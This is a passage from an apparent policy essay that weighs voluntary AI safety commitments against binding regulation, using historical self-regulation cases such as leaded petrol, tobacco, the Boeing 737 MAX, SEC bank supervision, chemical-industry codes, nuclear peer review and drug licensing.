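Neither clearer wording nor an audit would have saved Anthropic's promise to pause. The company had said clearly what it would do, though not when, and it announced the change itself, so an auditor would have had nothing to uncover. Competition is a more likely reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.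 If they are right, companies will keep such a promise only under a rule or an agreement that covers every serious competitor.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, since that sounds better than admitting they wanted the revenue. Competition is also a poor explanation for the White House scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the developers competing hardest at the frontier, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The less demanding promises probably failed mostly because nobody had defined or checked them, and the more demanding ones because rivals were close behind. If so, clearer commitments and audits could do much to improve public reporting, but a government would need binding rules to get developers to stop at a red line.

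### What would settle the matter

Observers learn little about a company when it keeps a promise that requires little sacrifice. Suppose they see a 50% chance that a developer would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. If developers that would do so keep an easy promise 95% of the time and other developers keep it 90% of the time, seeing the promise kept raises that chance to only 51%. If the promise requires a large sacrifice, and the two kinds of developer keep it 60% and 5% of the time, seeing it kept raises the chance from 50% to 92%, and seeing it broken lowers it to 30%. Nearly all the year-end deadlines in the White House accord require little sacrifice, so meeting them would be weak evidence that the companies would accept a large loss for safety.

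The closest case so far to a costly test of these commitments concerns military use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from earlier bans on military work. But when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No law required it to refuse, and a rival could take the money it gave up. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for this, and has more hope for stands that companies take now than for promises to take them later. Still, losing one customer is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a flagship model while competitors sell theirs.

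A better test would require a developer to state in advance which result would stop a release, and an outsider to confirm that the result had occurred. The developer would then have to wait while at least one rival went ahead, and publish the length of the delay and an estimate of the lost sales. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't show that the catastrophic risk is contained. Defenders of voluntary commitments could likewise agree to admit they were wrong if Anthropic released a model on schedule under those conditions, since with a clear lead it could not blame its competitors.

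## What followed when regulators deferred to industry in other technologies

AI developers have made formal safety promises only since 2023, so their record can't show what happens when a government relies on an industry for decades. Four older American cases can. In each, public authorities let companies supply the research, the tests or the estimates of risk on which their own decisions depended. All four ended badly, which is why investigators and historians have studied them so closely. They are therefore poor evidence of how often deference fails, but good evidence of how it fails. (Self-regulation has a better record in some other industries, including nuclear power.)

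### Leaded petrol and the study nobody funded

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". Leaded petrol still went on sale in February 1923. The Bureau of Mines tested the exhaust on animals, but General Motors paid for the work, and the bureau agreed to let the additive's makers approve its results before it published them.

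In October 1924 five men died and dozens of others fell ill after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales the following spring. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) shows that Charles Kettering of General Motors spoke first after the government officials and gave a history of the additive. Critics, including Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial poisons, feared that exhaust would slowly poison the public, but the industry replied that nobody had shown this.

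The question went to a committee of seven doctors and scientists. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, wrote that the conference had wanted an answer "if possible by January 1 next", about seven months away. They examined 252 men, about half of whom drove or serviced vehicles that ran on leaded petrol, and found no definite case of lead poisoning from the fuel. They saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its use. But they warned that harm might appear once millions of people had breathed the exhaust for years, and they asked for further publicly funded studies.

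They were right to be cautious. If nobody falls ill among 130 exposed people, the true rate of illness could be as high as 1 in 44, at the usual 95% confidence level. A seven-month study also cannot detect a disease that takes ten years to develop.

The government never paid for the further studies. For the next four decades most research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, whom Ethyl had made its medical adviser in 1925 and whose laboratory relied on the companies' money. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed some lead and that their bodies got rid of it. Anyone who thought ordinary exposure was dangerous had to prove it, and hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to try. In 1959 the Public Health Service accepted an increase in the amount of lead in petrol, while regretting that nobody had done the studies the committee had requested in 1926.

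Kehoe's position began to collapse in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The new Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after the conference. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

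Secrecy was partly to blame, but the larger problem was that the regulator had no research of its own and the industry had no reason to look hard for harm. AI developers likewise pay for much of the testing of frontier models, and they usually want it finished before a planned release. Such tests could easily miss a harm that builds up over years of use.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Outside researchers can query a released model cheaply, whereas few laboratories in the 1920s could measure small amounts of lead in blood. Developers also replace their models within months, while the additive stayed the same for decades. This limits how long people are exposed to any one model, but it makes slow harms harder to study, because a five-year study would be about models nobody still used.

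### What the cigarette makers knew

Tobacco companies had much more to hide. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, most of the large American cigarette makers published a joint statement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials. Nobody could enforce this pledge, which was at least as emphatic as any an AI company has made.

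*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes how tobacco companies' own research at the time confirmed that smoking was harmful. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty and supported research bodies that kept calling for more studies, so that a fairly settled question looked open. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette maker, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

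The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a warning, on packets and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death. Congress chose a much weaker warning, and from 1966 packets had to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The federal law also stopped states from requiring stronger labels.

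Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' files. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products in 2009, 55 years after the newspaper pledge.

Independent scientists had published strong evidence by 1954, and the government had accepted it by 1964, so hidden evidence doesn't explain the whole delay. Releasing the secret files earlier would mainly have destroyed the companies' credibility, which would have mattered to juries and probably to many smokers. It would not have stopped the companies from lobbying. A law that makes AI developers disclose their test results could have the same limited effect if legislators don't act on them.

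Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have published safety frameworks and called for transparency. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their products for decades, while Anthropic told prospective investors that AI might cause a catastrophe. Still, a company can admit a general danger and keep quiet about a particular one, and OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed their own staff's warnings. The draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, also closely resembles the history of the warning label.

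Another difference makes the AI case harder. Smoking killed so many people that statisticians could measure the effect even while the companies denied it. Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so a developer's private test results may be the only early evidence.

### Boeing employees certify the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before any airline can fly it, which makes aviation look like the opposite of tobacco. But for more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. It used to appoint these employees itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a programme it created in 2005, Boeing chooses and manages about 1,500 of them, called authorized representatives. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides on their careers.

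The most detailed account of what followed when regulators deferred to industry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the new plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, only 24 of them engineers. That was one employee for every 33 Boeing staff authorized to act for the FAA.

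The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

Boeing wanted to avoid expensive training for pilots who already flew the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator sessions, and that discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 its staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling MCAS new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

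A simulator test in 2012 had already shown the danger. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance of all four staying silent would have been one in 16. A shared cause is more likely, and an obvious one is that no rule required them to report the test.

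In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS, the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, more powerful. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

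The committee called this regulatory capture. A report by one party's staff deserves some caution, but an international panel that the FAA had commissioned made similar criticisms of the staffing and delegation. FAA managers also overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing in at least two other disputes about the safety of its aircraft, and more engineers would not have helped if managers ignored them.

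Delegation also had a good record before 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and review new or critical features itself, which seems sensible. This failed here because Boeing had a large financial reason to present a new feature as familiar, and the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which features were new.

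Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves authorized representatives individually, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Before delegating work on a critical new feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

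The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. It had taken over the final inspection of every new 737 MAX in 2019 and every new 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026). Also in 2022, it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years instead of the usual five, to require improvements, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). From September 2025, the FAA let Boeing inspect some finished planes in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). FAA and Boeing inspectors reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the final sign-off for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

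These checks cover finished planes, whereas MCAS was a design fault. The agency seems to have been more directly involved in reviewing designs. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems.

Having the FAA and Boeing inspect jets in alternating weeks was a good way to test whether the company's inspectors could be trusted. An AI regulator might want to copy this, but it would have far fewer products to compare. Boeing is now allowed to build 47 of its 737 MAX jets a month, so the FAA could compare hundreds of inspections in less than a year. A frontier developer releases perhaps a handful of major models in that time, and each differs from the last.

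The Boeing case otherwise closely resembles AI. AI developers test their own models under commercial pressure and decide how to describe a new ability. Some proposals would also let developers choose private verifiers to do the government's checking. But the FAA could judge Boeing's work against detailed standards and decades of accident reports. An AI agency that delegated testing today would have much less to check against, so it would depend even more on the developer's judgement. It also couldn't withdraw a model, as the FAA can ground a plane, once people had downloaded the weights.

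### Investment banks and their own risk models

In April 2004 the SEC, the US securities regulator, offered to supervise each independent investment bank as a whole group if the bank volunteered. European law required somebody to supervise large financial groups this way, and no American agency had that power over the independent investment banks. In return, the banks could use their own computer models to calculate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) their brokerage businesses had to hold. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

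A bank has good reason to build such a model well, since its own money is at stake, but the model can be badly wrong without anyone cheating. Suppose a bank owns 100 mortgages. In ten years of rising house prices, about 3% of such loans have defaulted each year, so the model treats every loan as a separate 3% risk. It puts the chance of more than 15 defaults in one year at less than one in ten million. But suppose house prices fall one year in 20 on average, and 40% of the loans default when they do. The real chance is then about one in 20, and ten years of records have a 60% chance of including no such year. A supervisor who checked the bank's arithmetic would find no error, and the bank would still have far too little capital.

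To catch that mistake, the SEC needed people who could question the banks' assumptions. It assigned seven people to examine parent companies with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2008 that the agency had admitted four of the five banks to the programme before finishing its inspections. Its staff had also known that Bear Stearns was concentrating on mortgage securities and was slow to update its mortgage models, but had not made the bank cut back.

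Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 while meeting the capital requirements of the SEC's voluntary supervision programme for investment banks. By the end of September, Lehman was bankrupt and Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme. He said that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", and that the programme had been flawed from the start because banks could opt in or out.

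That verdict is weaker evidence for binding limits on AI than it appears. Cox had a reason to blame the programme's voluntary design, and Congress for the gap in the law, rather than the way his agency ran the programme. According to the inspector general, SEC staff saw several of the problems and did not use the influence they had. A compulsory programme with the same seven people and the same models might have done no better. Citigroup and Washington Mutual were under compulsory federal supervision, and the government still had to rescue Citigroup and seize Washington Mutual.

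(A popular version of the story says that the 2004 rule removed a limit of about 12 to 1 on the banks' borrowing. That limit had not governed the parent companies, some of which had borrowed as heavily in the late 1990s.)

Regular stress tests, introduced later, were the change that most directly addressed regulators' reliance on banks' own models. In these tests, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in a severe recession. Banks still have their own estimates, but supervisors can compare them with the Federal Reserve's.

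Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks carry much the same risk as the SEC programme. Like Bear Stearns, a developer could comply until it failed. If several developers relied on the same biology tests, they would all miss any danger those tests failed to detect, just as banks with similar models missed the same risks.

The banks' risk models were much easier to check than anything AI developers have. A bank that expects to lose more than a certain amount on one trading day in 100 can count how often it does, and find out within a few years whether the model is wrong. No AI developer can check an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that way. The damage also spread differently. Investment banks collapsed because lenders demanded their money back all at once, and harm from a dangerous AI model wouldn't spread that way.

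### The California Report's other comparisons

Besides tobacco, Bommasani and colleagues examine the energy industry and the early internet, and draw from them the principle of trusting industry's expertise but verifying its claims. That principle later shaped the argument for SB 53.

In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming, and between 63% and 83% of their projections proved accurate, but the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have helped governments act earlier. It might have, but they also note that the company's forecasts agreed with those of academic scientists. Governments therefore already had a good independent estimate, and many still acted slowly. As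 with tobacco, verification would have made delay harder to excuse, but the interests behind the delay would have remained.

The internet is an example of early design choices that proved hard to reverse, more than of deference to companies. Its designers built it with public money for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program, written to count the machines on the network, copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Security gaps survived the move to commercial use because by then too many people depended on the existing design. Waiting to regulate AI can likewise make later rules harder to introduce. Bommasani and colleagues admit that AI differs, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

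They also give pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt requirements as examples of rules that worked. Regulators approve pesticides after studies of their toxicity, re-examine them as knowledge improves, and allow exemptions in emergencies. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, over the objections of carmakers. People have kept buying cars, and belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year by official estimates.

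These successes are encouraging for supporters of binding limits, but they came in easier conditions. Engineers can crash-test cars repeatedly, and people agree on what an injury is. The report itself notes that such rules apply to things that stay in one place or within one market, while software crosses borders. It also notes that a person can reduce the risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

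### How soon anyone noticed

The four main cases took very different lengths of time to correct.

| Case | Public warning | First federal restriction | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 conference | 1973, after 48 years | 1996 ban, after 71 years |
| Cigarettes | 1954, cancer studies | 1966 label, after 12 years | 2009 law, after 55 years |
| 737 MAX | October 2018 crash | March 2019 grounding, after 4 months | December 2020 law, after 26 months |
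| Investment banks | March 2008 collapse | September 2008, end of programme, after 6 months | July 2010 law, after 28 months |

The speed of correction depended more on how easily people could see the harm and trace its cause than on the quality of the regulator. The FAA and the SEC had deferred to industry about as much as the Public Health Service had, but plane crashes and bank failures were obvious, and investigators could trace their causes within months. Nobody could prove that leaded petrol or cigarettes had killed a particular person.

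AI harms could vary in how easily they are traced to their source. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems, they left records, and the developers disclosed the incidents soon afterwards. If someone used a model to help make a pathogen, the outbreak would be obvious, but its connection to the model might never be discovered. Quick correction also helps little if the first accident is very large. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes, but a single AI accident may do too much harm for a regulator to wait for one before acting.

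The disclosure rules and whistleblower protections in a law like SB 53 might have helped with tobacco. At Boeing, such a law would have protected an authorized representative who told the FAA about the ten-second test, but it would not have changed who paid the testers. Government evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act proposes would change that, if the agency had enough of them and its managers listened.

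The investment banks would probably have passed an audit under SB 53, since they followed their own models. An examiner would have needed a separate estimate of the risk, and the authority to insist on it, to catch their mistake. With leaded petrol, there was no damning long-term study for a company to disclose or an auditor to find. Somebody outside the industry had to pay for one, as the Surgeon General's committee had asked in January 1926.

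## Where self-regulation worked and what binding rules have cost

Famous failures like leaded petrol and the 737 MAX are a biased sample of what happens when industries police themselves. Suppose 100 industries police themselves and ten fail disastrously. If historians write about eight of those ten and two of the other 90, someone who reads all ten histories will put the failure rate at 80% instead of 10%.

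The record of binding rules is also biased. Regulators are criticized for decades if they approve a dangerous drug, but hardly anyone can name a patient who died because a good drug arrived two years late.

Researchers can avoid the first bias by studying a whole industry and comparing companies that joined a self-regulation programme with those that didn't. They have done this most thoroughly for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme.

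### Chemical companies that promised to do better

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries, like this one, that people distrust or think unsafe. At the end of the 1980s the main chemical association, now the American Chemistry Council, made its environmental code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

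The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody by 2000.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the toxic-release reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

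Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year (a standard deviation measures how widely plants vary around the expected amount of pollution). This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that second estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, though it is better evidence that the programme didn't help.

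The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. Such figures are still common. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, but without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

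Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If firms that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking at a firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Using only the differences in membership that come from such outside pressures gives a fairer test of the programme.

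The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), applied this approach to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so membership set plants back by nearly four years. The early draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference in pollution per employee, so the finding that membership brought no benefit is probably more reliable than the 15.9% figure.

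The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that it prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%. The paper suggests that safety often pays for itself through lower insurance and liability costs, whereas cutting pollution requires expensive equipment. That explanation is plausible, but the estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10% level, and members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12). For the 69% figure to be right, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members without the programme.

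Critics had long asked for outside checks, and from 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, although serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

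The content of the audits may explain this. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note in an early draft that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't set the level of emissions. Most of the programme was also no longer voluntary by then, as laws covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

The auditors in the White House accord will likewise check controls rather than results, so all six companies could pass without any model becoming safer.

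### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission asked for strict standards from the federal regulator and told the industry to police its own standards too. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

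The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a model for the oil industry, described INPO's inspections in 2011. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

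Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it there. The operators' mutual insurance company also saw the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

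Accounts differ on what mattered most to the success of self-regulation in nuclear power. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives and private peer review rather than federal authority or penalties. The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also describes a surprising success for self-regulation, but Rees thought the federal regulator played a large part in it. King and Lenox quote his description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

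Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested both explanations. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin, a senior executive there, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984, INPO inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately, and sent another team. Managers were defensive, and the plant kept running.

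On 31 March 1987, 15 months after the inspection that produced the lowest grade, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The NRC had also been slow. It had criticised the management in June 1986, but it learned about the sleeping only when General Electric engineers working at the plant reported it, after company managers had failed to fix the problem.

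INPO was more effective after the shutdown. Pate told the company's directors that the problem lay with senior management, and asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to the oil spill commission, INPO helped remove the company's leadership in 1988. Industry inspectors had diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but private pressure on the chief executive had not solved it, and solving it required a regulator that could close the plant.

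American reactors have become much more reliable since 1980. They ran at less than 60% of capacity that year and at about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It's hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where by 2002 acid had eaten through the steel reactor lid and left only about a centimetre of lining.

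### Asilomar and the power of a funder

Scientists wrote their own rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, including one that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group feared such bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

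About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They ruled out a few experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Any institution that wanted NIH money for this research had to follow the guidelines and set up a committee to check compliance. Scientists had drafted most of the rules, but a researcher who ignored them could now lose a laboratory's funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried an unapproved genetic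 treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. This is a good example of precautions that start strict and loosen with evidence, but it is weaker evidence that scientists' rules can prevent a catastrophe, because the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. The pause was also easier than one in AI would be, since it lasted only about seven months and almost nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique.

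NIH could enforce the guidelines because the researchers needed its money. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government wanting similar influence would have to control something else they need, such as permission to sell a model or access to advanced chips.

### Did licensing make reactors expensive?

Critics of binding limits often point to American nuclear power, where costs rose as safety rules multiplied. In 1966 a New York utility expected its Shoreham reactor to cost less than $100 million, but it cost about $6 billion. The reactor never sold power commercially, largely because the local county refused to take part in the evacuation plan that federal rules required after Three Mile Island.

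Rules can raise the cost of a nuclear plant by requiring more concrete, cable and inspection, or by changing during construction, so that builders have to tear out finished work. Delay is expensive even if nothing needs rebuilding. A utility that has borrowed $3 billion at 10% pays $300 million in interest for each extra year. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that repeated tightening of the rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

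Later research attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But some of the extra engineers and supervisors were surely there to satisfy inspectors, so it isn't easy to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management. High interest rates and weaker demand for electricity also led utilities to delay or cancel plants.

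Other countries had safety regulators but not the same increase in costs. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far more in the United States than in most of the others, and they fell in South Korea, which kept building similar designs. This suggests that unstable rules and one-off designs raised costs more than licensing itself. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia also fit this explanation. The NRC approved their construction and operation together in 2012, but they cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion, partly because builders started before the detailed design was ready.

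If regulation did stop some reactors, it also caused deaths. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, and that nuclear power caused well under one. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause roughly 200 deaths annually. Safety rules based only on the risk of reactor accidents do not account for those deaths.

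A rule change halfway through training a frontier model could also waste a lot of money. But training takes months rather than a decade, so a regulator could more easily apply new rules only to the next model.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

The best-known success of any licensing system comes from drug regulation. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, in the United States. Under a 1938 law Merrell had to show that the drug was safe, but the drug would be approved automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more.

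In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended automatic approval and tightened control of trials. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so the case is strong evidence for safety review before sale, but it provides little evidence about the new effectiveness requirement.

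Economists criticised that requirement most. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, and that the loss to patients far exceeded what they saved by avoiding useless drugs. But the decline had begun before 1962, and Britain had a similar decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that during the 1960s the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If British companies faced the same scientific difficulties without the American law, the law roughly halved American research productivity.

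British companies were still regulated, though. From 1964 they submitted new drugs to a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal power. The industry's associations promised that members would not sell a drug against its advice, and the promise largely held until compulsory licensing began in 1971. The voluntary system succeeded, but a government committee made the decisions and a law was on its way.

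Estimates of lives lost to delay are difficult to verify. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell still had a point, because similar drugs without those effects save heart patients, and the FDA was slow to approve them for this use. The effectiveness rule also had benefits. When officials reviewed more than 3,400 products that had entered the market before 1962, they judged about a thousand ineffective.

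Congress later reduced the delays without giving the decision back to companies. From 1992 drug makers paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Much of the harm that critics attribute to licensing may therefore come from understaffing, although rushed reviews can also cause harm.

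### Could frontier AI copy INPO?

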